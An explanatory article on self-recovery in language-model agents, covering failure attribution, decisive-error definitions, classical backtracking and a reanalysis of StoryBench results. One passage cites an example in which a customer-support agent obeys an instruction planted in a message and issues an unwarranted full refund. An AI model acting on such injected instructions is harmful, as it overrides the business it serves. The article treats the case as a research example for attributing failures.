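# Self-recovery in language-model agents: whether models can trace a failure to an earlier decision and revise it

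## What self-recovery means and what a test of it must show

A language-model agent is a language model that works toward a goal in steps. At each step it chooses an action, usually a call to a tool such as a search engine, a file system or a booking site, and receives the result before choosing the next. The harness is the software around the model that runs the tools, keeps the history and passes the results back. A trace is the time-ordered record of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations during a run. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) defines self-recovery as the process by which an agent resolves an error through its own later reasoning and actions, without further outside help. In one of the paper's traces, an agent looking for flights typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, recognized the mistake one step later, and three steps after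 that reopened the airline's site to resume the search.

That mistake was still on the screen when the agent corrected it, but many are not. An early choice limits what later choices can achieve, and a bad one may cause no visible trouble for a long while. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. In half of them, the error that eventually caused the failure had occurred by step 7, while the first outward sign of trouble typically came around step 16. They usefully distinguish an error, which is a problem at some step, from a failure, which is the bad outcome of a whole run. Agents correct many errors before they lead to failure.

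### The hotel and the flight

Suppose a user asks a travel-booking agent to arrange three nights in Lisbon from June 10, and the trace runs like this.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for hotels | A list of rooms; the cheapest is non-refundable |
| 2 | Book the cheapest room, June 10 to 13 | Confirmation and a charge of €300 |
| 3 | Book an airport car for the evening of June 10 | Confirmation |
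| 4 | Buy a museum ticket for June 12 | Confirmation |
| 5–6 | Reserve a restaurant for June 12; draft the itinerary | Confirmation; a finished draft |
| 7–8 | Search two airlines for flights | No seats |
| 9 | Search the last airline that flies the route | One flight with seats, landing on June 11 |

Every booking went through, and nothing at step 2 looked wrong at the time. The hotel booking was a first-pass decision, meaning that the agent was making it for the first time and did not yet know of any failure. A dependency is a link through which one decision determines what later decisions can be or achieve. The airport car depends on the hotel booking because the agent took the car's date from it. The museum ticket has no such dependency because it is valid whichever day the traveler lands.

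### Notice, locate, choose, redo

To recover, the agent has to notice that the plan has failed, locate the decision responsible, choose a better one, and redo whatever depended on the old one.

The flight listing at step 9 is an ordinary search result with no error message, so the agent can notice the problem only by comparing the listing with the hotel's dates. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how much the lack of an error message matters by making one tool call go wrong in each of many simulated runs. Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked, so the 58.8% figure overstates how well they detect plausible wrong values.

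Locating the mistake is harder because the problem appears in the flight search, but the search itself was done correctly. The agent might blame the choice to look for hotels before flights, the choice of a non-refundable rate, or the user's dates. Researchers use the term "decisive error" for, roughly, the earliest decision whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and "failure attribution" for the task of identifying that decision in the trace of a failed run. An agent that skips this task tends to fix the visible result and leave the source alone, which *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls symptom patching. In the Lisbon example, the agent would correct the arrival date in the itinerary while the hotel still expects a guest on June 10 and may cancel the whole stay when nobody appears. Hu and colleagues restarted agents in the middle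 of failed desktop workflows, and in 1,539 of these cases the mistake was in an application other than the one then on screen. Without hints, the agents went back to the application containing the mistake in only 33% of runs, and none of the other runs recovered.

Choosing a better decision does not mean making the choice that would have been right at step 2. At step 2 the agent should have checked flights first or paid extra for a refundable room; by step 9 the €300 is gone. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* lists the moves that remain open to a system at such a point: *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) includes retracting invalid states, replaying work, compensating for effects on the outside world, and taking another branch. *Revisable by Design* (2026) puts a price on the decision. Its setting is slightly different, since there a user changes the request in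 mid-run, but the structure carries over. The agent picks how far back to go, which actions will offset effects already out in the world, and how to continue, and the cost of adapting is

cost of adapting = cost of the compensating actions + cost of the abandoned work.

If the traveler can stay until June 14, the agent can keep the booking, tell the hotel that the traveler will arrive late, and add a night at the end for €100. A new three-night booking would cost another €300 and waste the old one. The cheaper repair keeps the original decision, so an evaluator who looks only for a reversal of step 2 would miss it.

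The agent then has to redo the affected steps. It must move the car to June 11 and change the dates in the itinerary, but it can keep the museum ticket and the restaurant. Checking each step on its own can easily miss a step that needs redoing. Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, gives the example of an agent that has filtered hotels by location and then by rating when the user asks to be near the airport instead. A checker that looks only at the rating filter keeps its result because the user's rating preference has not changed, even though the filter ran on the wrong set of hotels. The general trade-off, described in *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (2026), is that correcting only the changed fact is not enough, but recomputing everything may waste work. One remedy, in *REVISE* (2026), is to log which data each step read, so that after a change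 only the steps that used the changed data, and those downstream of them, need attention.

An agent can be better at one of the four parts of recovery and worse at another. In Kraishan's runs, models that reason at length before answering noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and the two groups recovered about equally often. A trace also may not show every part. Duan and colleagues found 725 errors that agents resolved by themselves, and in 172 of these cases the trace held no identifiable moment of recognition. An agent that switches between two product pages for several steps and then buys the right product has recovered, even though nobody can identify where it diagnosed the error.

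### What looks like self-recovery and is something else

The behavior closest to self-recovery is the plain retry. In a memory-free retry, a fresh copy of the agent, which has not seen the failed attempt, starts the task again. It may happen to search for flights first and succeed, but it has not traced the failure to an earlier decision. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of problem by whether a retry helps. A slip, such as a robot arm's missed grasp, usually goes away when the agent repeats the action. A trap does not, because the strategy itself is wrong. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, for example, the key turns only counterclockwise, and most agents first try clockwise. On the tasks where the scene could be reset, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 45% of cases at the first attempt. Up to two memory-free retries raised that to 62%, and retries that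 kept the history of the earlier attempts raised it to 86%. An agent that learned nothing from its failure could therefore achieve 17 of the 41 percentage points gained with history.

Repeated sampling does the same thing on purpose, with several independent attempts from which someone picks the best or takes a majority vote. Any self-correction method must therefore do better than repeated sampling with the same amount of compute. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* for a method in which copies of a model debate one another's answers. With nine responses per problem on grade-school mathematics, debate reached 83.0% accuracy and majority vote reached 88.2%. Sampling is also unsuitable for tasks like the Lisbon trip, where three independent attempts would book three hotel rooms.

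Outside correction does part of the recovery for the agent. If a user says the hotel dates are the problem, the user has located the error, and the agent's later success is evidence only about the remaining steps, choosing and redoing. If the user says only that the plan has failed, the agent still has to do everything except notice the failure. Rollback, which returns the environment, the agent's context or both to an earlier saved point, can also count as help if the agent doesn't pick that point itself. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Lost in Recovery* that production websites and operating systems often can't be reset, and they distinguish rollback by reset from recovery in which the agent restores an earlier state through its own actions.

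Rechecking a single answer overlaps with self-recovery in an agent, but the tasks differ. A model reviewing its solution to a mathematics problem can see the whole solution, and no one has yet acted on any of its steps. A good or bad result on one task does not establish how well the model would do on the other.

Much of the early debate concerned that last task. In *Reflexion* (March 2023), Shinn, Berman and colleagues had an agent write itself a lesson after a failed attempt, reset the environment and try again with the lesson in memory. Agents using the method completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator, though they did so by starting over with notes rather than by repairing the failed attempt. In *Self-Refine*, published the same month, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues had one model draft, criticize and rewrite a single output. Scores rose by about 20 points on average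 over seven tasks but hardly at all in mathematics, where ChatGPT's feedback in 94% of cases was that everything looked good. That October, Huang and colleagues argued that the reported gains in reasoning had come from outside information. When they used the correct answers to decide when revision should stop, GPT-4 went from 95.5% to 97.5% on grade-school mathematics; when the model had to judge for itself, two rounds of review lowered its score to 89.0%. Models could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, so they sometimes replaced right ones. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reported that models had trouble locating mistakes but could correct them once told where they were. The belief by the end of 2023 was that models could fix an error someone else had pointed out but seldom found one unaided. The evidence came from models of that time and largely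 from single questions; later sections give newer results.

### Why success rates hide recovery

A test that checks only whether an agent produces a valid trip would pass both an agent that checks flights first and books everything once, and one that books the hotel too early, notices at step 9 and has the trip in order by step 14. Xie and colleagues found a similar difference in robot tasks. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol both succeeded on 47.5% of tasks at the first attempt, but Opus did so without any error on 15.0% of tasks and GPT-6.1-Sol on 5.0%. In the other successful runs, the agent made an error and repaired it. Such runs made up 68% of Opus's first-attempt successes and 87% of GPT-6 Astra's. In coding, Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs by models from 2025 included recovery from at least one error. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which contains 1,000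 traces from tool-using agents, also reports a mix of correct and incorrect steps in both successes and failures.

A failed run can also hide a successful recovery, because an agent can repair its error and then fail for an unrelated reason. Among the runs in which Duan and colleagues saw every annotated error resolved, only 60.0% completed the task. A high score on fresh tasks is a weak guide to how well an agent recovers from a mistake. In the desktop study by Hu and colleagues, GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of tasks from a clean start but recovered in only 21.7% of cases when it resumed from the middle of its own failed runs. Those runs came from the tasks that were hardest for it, which widens the gap, but one could not have predicted the recovery rate from the completion rate. Most evaluations do not examine what happens after a mistake. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) sorted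 64 benchmarks by what they measure and found that 24 report only outcomes, 25 add quantities such as progress or cost, and 15 diagnose the process.

A test of self-recovery therefore has to start from runs in which something has gone wrong. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) counts a recovery opportunity only when the agent leaves the path to its goal, and it excludes tasks with no such opportunity rather than giving them full marks. Branching-story tests such as StoryBench are designed to produce such runs, with early choices whose consequences appear much later. The test also has to measure how much runs vary by chance. Kraishan ran the same model twice on the same task with no fault, and the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Compared with a single clean run, three of the four faults in that study would have looked harmful even though their effects were within ordinary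 variation.

The evaluator should also check more than the final screen, which can look exactly as it did before the error even though a hidden setting has changed. To catch such changes, Bang and colleagues take the restored state, replay the remaining actions of a run known to succeed, and check whether the task still succeeds. For the Lisbon trip, the evaluator would check that the flight, car and hotel bookings themselves agree, rather than relying on the itinerary.

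Some mistakes cause damage that the agent cannot undo. *Agent System Operations* (2026) reports an experiment in which a diagnostic tool identified the exact faulty step in all 72 faulty runs. The remaining failures were those in which a harmful action had become irreversible before the next check. The non-refundable room is a mild example. If the user's budget had no spare €100, a scoring rule that accepts only the original budget would mark even the best repair available at step 9 as a failure.

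## Theory: why one failure seldom reveals which decision caused it

A failed run gives an agent one result for many decisions. AI researchers have called this the credit assignment problem since the early 1960s, when they were writing programs to play checkers and chess. A game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, but the program has made a vast number of choices, and the result alone does not show which ones mattered. Blaming every choice equally works only if the choices contribute more or less independently, and in chess it would penalize the good moves in a lost game as much as the blunder.

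Language-model agents have the same problem over long runs. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, point out that a single score gives little guidance about a run that may contain hundreds of actions. Suppose that exactly one of ten decisions is at fault and that the agent can learn only whether a run passed or failed. Three pass-or-fail results have only eight possible combinations, too few to distinguish ten decisions, so even the best plan can need four tests after the original failure, which shows only that a fault exists.

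Agents usually see more than whether they passed or failed. In the Lisbon example, the flight listing showed an arrival on June 11, so any decision that involved a date could be at fault. But an error often appears at a later step than the one that caused it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent checks the order, decides to grant the refund, and then calls the refund tool. The tool call does the damage, but the agent made the decision one step earlier.

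### What makes an error decisive

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the formal definition that later studies have largely adopted. Take the trace τ of a failed run and a mistaken action at step t. Keep everything before t as it was, replace the action with a correct one, and carry on properly from there. If the run now succeeds, the error at t is decisive. Several steps may pass this test, so the definition takes the earliest:

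C(τ) = { t : correcting step t turns the failure into a success }

t* = the smallest t in C(τ)

For the Lisbon trip, t* is step 2. If the agent had checked flights before paying for a room, it would have booked the hotel from June 11, and the later steps would have been correct. Correcting step 3, the airport car, would still leave the hotel booked for the wrong night.

"Carry on properly" can mean two things. Zhang and colleagues correct the later actions as well, whereas *ReCast* (2026) has the system itself run again from the corrected step. Suppose an agent harmlessly misspells a search term at step 1 and makes a fatal mistake at step 5. Under the first reading, every action after step 1 becomes correct and the run succeeds, so the misspelling counts as the cause because it is the earliest step whose correction leads to success. Human annotators would presumably overlook it, since Zhang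 and colleagues had them look for the most serious mistakes. Under the second reading, the agent may well repeat the mistake at step 5, in which case the misspelling no longer counts as the cause. However, the answer then depends on the agent's skill, because a stronger agent might have avoided the later mistake.

Experts can also disagree about which actions were mistakes. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the steps responsible for failure in 289 logs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. In the paper's opening example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code, so they blame different steps. The paper argues that much of the low accuracy in earlier tests, such as the 14.2% that Zhang and colleagues reported for their best method, comes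 from requiring a single answer rather than from weak models.

### Where the definition breaks down

Suppose an agent planning a trip overpays by €80 for the room and then, independently, by €80 for the flight. The budget had only €100 to spare, so the money runs out and the trip fails. Correcting either overpayment would have saved the trip, so both decisions pass the test. Under the earliest-step rule, the room gets all the blame, although the flight mattered just as much.

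If the budget instead has only €50 to spare, correcting the room or the flight alone doesn't prevent the failure, because the other is still €80 over. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one at which a single corrected action would reverse the failure. If the rest of the run stays the same, this trip has no such step, despite two plain mistakes. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the room would still be the decisive step, but only because the later flight purchase is corrected too.

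Philosophers study what caused a particular outcome under the heading of actual causation. The everyday test is whether the outcome would have happened without the event, and by that test neither purchase in the €50 case caused the failure. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's account extends the test to altered circumstances. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome depends on it under some permitted way of fixing the other circumstances. If the flight had been correctly priced, success would have depended on the price of the room, so the room counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, so does the flight.

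The account also handles a mistake that prevents another. Suppose an agent deletes a needed file at step 4, and would otherwise have overwritten it at step 6. If the agent runs again with step 4 corrected, it overwrites the file and still fails, so the simple test doesn't identify the deletion as a cause, even though it destroyed the file. Halpern and Pearl's test can hold step 6 as it actually went, with no overwriting, and correcting step 4 then prevents the failure. The number of combinations to consider grows quickly, though. With ten decisions, testing each one means choosing which of the other nine to hold fixed, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

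*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler, more practical test, inspired by Halpern and Pearl, that changes one step at a time. For each step in a failed trace, a model proposes three small corrections, and the step counts as responsible if at least one of them leads to success. Across more than 3,000 problems in mathematics, coding, question answering and medical browsing, the method found a working repair for 555 of 1,299 failures. In most of the repaired traces, only one or two steps counted as responsible. This is encouraging for an agent looking for something to fix, but only the coding outcomes came from real reruns, and a model predicted the rest. The other 57% of failures remain ambiguous. Some may have needed two changes or information that the agent never retrieved, and in others the three proposals may have missed the right correction.

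Another way to treat joint faults is to divide the blame. Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much a step adds to the chance of failure over the possible combinations of the other steps. In the €100 case, it would give each overpayment half the blame. Shah tested it on an artificial model with three steps, in which failure required the first two to go wrong together. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the first two steps and about zero for the third. Equal shares divide responsibility fairly, but they don't show which purchases to correct. With €100 to spare, the agent needs to correct only one purchase and should pick whichever is cheaper to change, while with €50 it has to correct both.

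When several repairs would each work, researchers use different rules to choose among them. *ReCast* takes the earliest step and can therefore call its target "unique by definition". *DeFA* (2026) compares candidates by how directly they explain the failure and how strong the evidence for them is. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses preset principles to distinguish the step that introduced an error from steps that passed it on. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) chooses the first point that blocked recovery rather than the earliest deviation. Suppose the Lisbon hotel had allowed free cancellation until noon, and noon passed while the agent was reserving the restaurant at step 5. The earliest-step rule would still select the booking at step 2, while the blocked-recovery rule would select step 5. Designers can use the first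 answer to prevent the problem and the second to help agents recover in time.

One success after a correction could be luck, because the agent may choose differently when it runs again and its tools may return different results. Shah therefore reruns the trace many times from each step, letting the agent choose again at that step and all later ones, and measures how often the run fails. Suppose step 1 doesn't affect the outcome, and 30% of the time the agent makes a choice at step 2 that guarantees failure. If it made that choice in the original run, the reruns would give these results:

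| Rerun from | Share of reruns that fail |
|---|---|
| Step 1 (irrelevant) | 30% |
| Step 2 (the fatal choice) | 30% |
| Step 3 | 100% |

Step 1 appears as responsible for the failure as step 2, but only because rerunning from step 1 also gives the agent another chance at step 2. Shah's remedy is to pick the latest step at which a new choice still makes a clear difference, which is step 2 here. Picking the earliest such step from the same reruns would have pointed to step 1. Shah has shown that the method finds faults planted in small artificial models, but tools with real side effects were outside its scope.

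Such reruns are often impossible for agents in real use. Oh and colleagues note that an agent cannot take back a sent email or restore a deleted file to try the step again. Even where reruns are possible, Xia and colleagues warn that changing one step often alters later prompts, tool results and the coordination between agents, so different reruns may identify different steps as the cause. In their own method, a model reads the trace and judges what a correction would have done. This takes much less work than rerunning the agent, but the model's judgment is not tested by experiment.

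Oh and colleagues score steps without rerunning anything. They compare how likely a model is to take an action before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results:

advantage of an action = β × log(probability after training ÷ probability before training)

Here β is a constant from the training, and the advantage is how much better the action is than the model's average action in the same situation. The paper proves that the formula is exact for an optimally trained model, which real models only approximate. A low advantage means that an action is poor in general, not that it caused a particular failure. A choice that works 95% of the time can still cause a failure, and an agent that abandons it after one bad result may well switch to something worse.

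### Two ways of going back

Long before language models, programs that solved problems by trial and error had to decide which choice to undo when they got stuck. Chronological backtracking undoes the most recent choice that still has an untried option. Dependency-directed backtracking returns to a choice that contributed to the failure. *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (Stallman and Sussman, 1976) describes a program that used the second method to analyze electronic circuits. With each fact it deduced, the program stored a justification, meaning the rule and the earlier facts it had used. After a failure, it could follow these justifications back to the assumptions involved and leave unrelated ones alone.

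Doyle (1976), in *The Use of Dependency Relationships in the Control of Reasoning*, extended this record-keeping into a process called truth maintenance. A fact is "in" while the program has support for it and "out" otherwise. When the support for one fact changes, the program re-examines only the facts that the change might affect. If the hotel date in Lisbon changed, the program would re-examine the car but not the museum ticket. Doyle also describes storing each set of choices that has proved impossible, so that the program can reject any later plan that contains it. *An Assumption Based TMS*, a later paper on truth maintenance systems, also lists avoiding previously discovered contradictions as one of their benefits.

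Ginsberg's *Dynamic Backtracking* illustrates the difference with a map of the United States on which neighboring states must have different colors. A program colors the states along the Mississippi, then some western states, then the whole East. When it returns to the West, it finds no color left for Nevada. Chronological backtracking soon starts recoloring eastern states such as New York, which cannot help because the states along the Mississippi separate the East from the West. The program may try every coloring of the East before it reconsiders Arizona, whose color might have caused the problem.

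An agent that always undoes its latest choice first can waste many attempts. Suppose it makes ten two-way choices in a row and learns only at the end whether it succeeded. The option it picks at choice 3 guarantees failure, while either option works at each of the other nine. Seven choices follow choice 3, so that option leads to 2⁷ = 128 possible endings, all of them failures. After reaching one, the agent can try the other 127 before it returns to choice 3. With a correct dependency record, it would go back to choice 3 immediately.

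An agent without such a record could do better than 127 by changing one choice at a time and leaving the other nine as they were. Working backward from choice 10, it would fail seven times and succeed on the eighth attempt. This works only if changing one choice is enough to fix the failure. If the agent has to change two of the ten choices together, all ten single changes fail, and there are 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs to try. A run of 100 choices has 4,950 pairs.

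Dependency records have drawbacks too. A program that jumps back to Arizona can discard a valid coloring of the East, which Ginsberg's method is designed to keep. The list of forbidden combinations can also grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so his method deletes entries once the choices behind them have changed. For language-model agents, a more basic difficulty is that the trace lists events in chronological order and usually does not state which decisions depended on which. The agent has to infer the dependencies from the text, and if it overlooks one, it may search in the wrong place. It can easily fall back on revisiting recent decisions instead, and models in the StoryBench tests backtracked only a short way. The classical programs could also undo a choice without consequences, but an agent that has paid for a hotel room cannot.

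### What a failure costs and what it teaches

Recovery requires the agent to notice, locate, choose and redo, and it can fail at any of the four. The chance of getting through all of them is

P(recovery) = P(notice) × P(locate) × P(choose) × P(redo),

where each chance assumes that the agent has managed the parts before it. Moderate losses compound quickly.

| Chance of success at each part | Chance of recovery |
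|---|---|
| 90% | 66% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 70% | 24% |

A single weak part can keep the whole recovery rate low. An agent that manages three parts 90% of the time but locates the error only 40% of the time recovers in 29% of cases. Making it perfect at the other three parts would raise that to 40%, while raising its locating rate to 80% would give 58%. The formula leaves out lucky recoveries, in which an agent fixes the failure without diagnosing the error, so it understates how often runs end well. Further attempts also help, and three independent attempts with a 41% chance each would give a 79% chance that at least one works. But one agent's attempts are unlikely to be independent, since an agent that has misread a failure may misread it again. In many settings, each attempt also does further damage.

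Revising a decision seems harder than making it the first time because, besides choosing again, the agent must find the decision that caused the failure and redo whatever depended on it.

The argument for the other side is that the agent has new evidence. The amount depends on how well it can locate the fault. The ten-choice example has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible endings, and a failure that the agent cannot explain rules out only one. If the agent traces the failure to the option it took at choice 3, it can rule out all 512 endings that include that option.

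Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents*, built a system around this idea. It keeps a list of possible repairs, each with a priority. A repair that keeps failing moves down the list, and its failure can change the priority of related repairs. For instance, if one flight is unavailable because the airport has closed, booking any other flight into that airport is also less likely to work. The system keeps the list when it rolls back the environment, so it still has a record of what it has tried.

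Whether the evidence from a failure outweighs the extra work of revising depends partly on how many options the decision had. Suppose only one option is right and the agent can only guess. With two options, its first guess is right half the time. If that guess fails and the agent correctly traces the failure to this decision, it knows the other option is right, so revising beats a fresh guess as long as the agent both locates the decision and redoes it successfully more than half the time. With ten options, ruling one out raises the chance of guessing right only from 10% to 11%, so the agent would have to do both more than 90% of the time. An agent can learn more from a real failure, since the way one option fails may also count against similar options.

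The comparison changes again if the alternative is to restart the whole task. An agent that retries without memory of its first attempt has to get every decision right, including those it got right the first time. If it has a 90% chance of getting each of ten decisions right, it succeeds 35% of the time. Revising is slightly better, at 41%, if the agent manages each of the four parts of recovery 80% of the time. If it manages each part only 75% of the time, revising succeeds 32% of the time, and restarting is the better choice, provided that the environment allows it.

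## Branching-story tests: StoryBench and its two modes

StoryBench (Wan and Ma, June 2025) has a model play an interactive story to test whether it can trace a failure to an earlier decision. The model chooses an option wherever the plot branches, and in one mode it must work out for itself which earlier choice led to a bad ending. The story comes from the game *The Invisible Guardian*. At the start, the hero, Xiao Tu, returns to Shanghai and visits a former teacher, who asks whether Xiao Tu betrayed the leaders of the student union. The model can deny it or stay silent.

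Wan and Ma transcribed the game by hand from the prologue to the fifth chapter, producing 311 scenes and 86 choice points. They arranged these as a directed acyclic graph, in which links run one way and never lead back to an earlier point. Some stretches are simple chains of scenes. In others, an early event affects a much later one, several decisions depend on one another, or more than one route leads to a good ending.

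A player who sees the teacher's question for the first time has little information, so a wrong first choice doesn't necessarily show poor reasoning. After a bad ending, the player knows more, and the test can measure whether a model uses that knowledge.

### How the two modes work

Suppose that a model picks the wrong option at choice 12, and that this pick leads to a bad ending just after choice 17.

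In Immediate Feedback mode, the model learns right after choice 12 that its pick was wrong. It then picks again, so it never has to search for the cause of a failure.

In Self Recovery mode, the model gets no feedback after its mistake at choice 12. It plays on through choices 13 to 17 and reaches the bad ending. It must then name the earliest decision that went wrong, and it restarts from that choice. If it names choice 16, the mistake at choice 12 remains and the story is likely to end badly again, but if it names choice 12 and picks a better option, it can continue the story.

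Self Recovery therefore tests whether the model can locate a mistake and choose better, but not whether it can notice that something went wrong. Correcting the mistake is also easier than in most agent work. The story returns to the named point without penalty, and the model makes all the later choices again, so it doesn't have to work out which ones are still valid. In the Lisbon example, this would be like getting the €300 back and having every later booking canceled automatically.

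In Self Recovery, models often picked the same wrong option more than ten times, which stalled the run. Wan and Ma therefore had the test reveal the correct answer after nine failures in a row at one choice point.

### What the scores count

A pick here means one selection at a choice point, so a model that returns to a choice point makes another pick there.

| Measure | How it is calculated |
|---|---|
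| Overall accuracy | correct picks ÷ all picks, including retries |
| First-try accuracy | choice points answered correctly on the first pick ÷ choice points reached |
| Hard or easy accuracy | correct picks at hard (or easy) choice points ÷ all picks at those points |
| Retry count | number of times the model had to go back and choose again |
| Longest correct sequence | largest number of correct picks in a row |
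| Success count | number of runs that completed the story |

Wan and Ma treat overall and first-try accuracy as measures of knowledge retention, or how well a model remembers what it has read in the story. They treat hard accuracy and the retry count as measures of sequential reasoning, the ability to follow consequences through several linked decisions.

### Results with immediate feedback

The four models were ByteDance's Doubao 1.5-pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. All date from 2024 or early 2025. Each played ten runs in this mode.

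| | Doubao 1.5-pro | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 81.0% | 71.9% | 74.9% | 70.5% |
| First-try accuracy | 79.1% | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% |
| Hard accuracy | 74.5% | 66.9% | 69.4% | 60.2% |
| Easy accuracy | 88.7% | 77.4% | 81.4% | 84.9% |
| Retries | 14.7 | 24.7 | 20.9 | 26.4 |
| Longest correct sequence | 10.0 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 10.2 |
| Completed runs | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

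Doubao had the highest accuracy, but Claude completed far more runs. Wan and Ma argue that completion matters more, because high accuracy on individual choices means little if the model never finishes the story.

If most choice points offered two options, as the teacher's question does, guessing would give a first-try accuracy of 50%, and GPT-4o's 63.5% would be a modest score. Telling a model that its pick was wrong would also reveal the right answer, and the models did need few second corrections in this mode. Doubao's figures imply about 13 missed choice points and 14.7 wrong picks per completed run, or 1.1 wrong picks per missed point. For DeepSeek-R1, the ratio was 1.2.

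### Did models do worse without feedback?

Wan and Ma ran Self Recovery in two batches of five runs per model. The first batch used the original text with no limit on input length. Results were poor, so for the second batch they removed words likely to trigger the models' content filters, such as terms for weapons, and limited each turn's input to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

The paper reports successes as counts, but one mode has ten runs and the other has five in each batch, so comparing the counts directly is misleading. The results below are rates.

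| Model | Immediate Feedback | Self Recovery, first batch | Self Recovery, second batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5-pro | 30% (3 of 10) | 20% (1 of 5) | 20% (1 of 5) |
| GPT-4o | 30% (3 of 10) | 0% (0 of 5) | 40% (2 of 5) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% (8 of 10) | 40% (2 of 5) | 0% (0 of 5) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% (5 of 10) | 0% (0 of 5) | 20% (1 of 5) |

Wan and Ma conclude that all the models performed worse in Self Recovery. Across all runs, completions fell from 19 of 40 in Immediate Feedback to 7 of 40 in Self Recovery. But the two modes did not always give a model its input in the same way. GPT-4o already had filtered text and the 5,000-token limit in Immediate Feedback, so the fair comparison for it is with the second Self Recovery batch, where its rate was 40% rather than 30%. The other three models played Immediate Feedback without the limit, so the first batch is the closer match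 for them. On these matched comparisons, completions across the four models fell from 19 of 40 (48%) to 5 of 20 (25%).

That still suggests a decline, though the samples are very small. Two successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Claude's results are the strongest evidence. It completed 8 of 10 runs with feedback and 2 of 10 without. If the mode made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. But five of the ten runs without feedback had the input limit, and Claude completed none of them.

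Some failures also had nothing to do with recovery. Wan and Ma kept runs in which a content filter blocked the model, a server timed out, or the model gave an option's number when the test required a choice point's label. They describe such cases as comparatively infrequent, but GPT-4o was the model most prone to filter problems and interruptions, and the batch in which it completed nothing was the one from which no runs had been removed.

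### Accuracy in completed runs

The Self Recovery results leave accuracy blank wherever a model completed no run in the batch.

| Self Recovery, first batch / second batch | Doubao 1.5-pro | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 69.7% / 73.7% | – / 60.8% | 68.4% / – | – / 70.2% |
| First-try accuracy | 83.1% / 83.3% | – / 58.6% | 68.3% / – | – / 75.4% |
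| Hard accuracy | 58.3% / 62.2% | – / 52.8% | 60.4% / – | – / 62.5% |
| Easy accuracy | 93.1% / 90.3% | – / 72.7% | 77.2% / – | – / 88.2% |
| Choice points where the test revealed the answer | 2 / 1 | – / 0 | 0 / – | – / 2 |

The averages for Immediate Feedback evidently leave out unfinished runs too. Claude's mean retry count there was 20.88. Ten whole numbers cannot have that average, but eight can (167 ÷ 8), and Claude completed eight runs. GPT-4o's 24.67 likewise fits its three completed runs (74 ÷ 3). The accuracy figures therefore describe only successful runs. In Self Recovery, the figures for Doubao and DeepSeek-R1 come from one run each, and those for Claude and GPT-4o come from two runs each.

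This matters for the paper's most surprising result, that first-try accuracy was higher without feedback for Doubao (from 79.1% to about 83%) and DeepSeek-R1 (from 65.2% to 75.4%). It was level for Claude and lower for GPT-4o. The longest correct sequence also grew for three of the models, and for Doubao it went from 10 to 15 and 16. Wan and Ma suggest that frequent corrections may disrupt a model's grasp of the whole story. Selection is a simpler explanation. If runs with many wrong first picks seldom reach the end in the harder mode, the completed runs will mostly be those that went well from the start.

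Overall accuracy moved the other way for Doubao because that measure counts every retry. The percentages for Doubao's one completed run in the first batch fit 89 picks, 62 of them correct, at 59 choice points. Doubao got 49 of those points right the first time and missed ten. At two of the ten, it failed nine times each and the test revealed the answer, which accounts for 18 of its 27 wrong picks. The other nine were at the remaining eight points.

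DeepSeek-R1's completed run shows the same pattern. Its percentages are consistent with 34 wrong picks at 15 missed choice points. Eighteen of those picks came from the two points where the test revealed the answer. Across both runs, the models quickly resolved 21 missed points, with about 1.2 wrong picks each, almost the same rate as when they received immediate feedback. At the remaining four points, they were still wrong after nine attempts.

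Models finished the story without any revealed answers in 4 of 40 Self Recovery runs, two by Claude and two by GPT-4o. Doubao finished two more runs and DeepSeek-R1 one, all with at least one answer revealed. Wan and Ma credit DeepSeek-R1 with the ability to revise accurately while backtracking, but in this mode it finished only one of its ten runs, and that run had two answers revealed.

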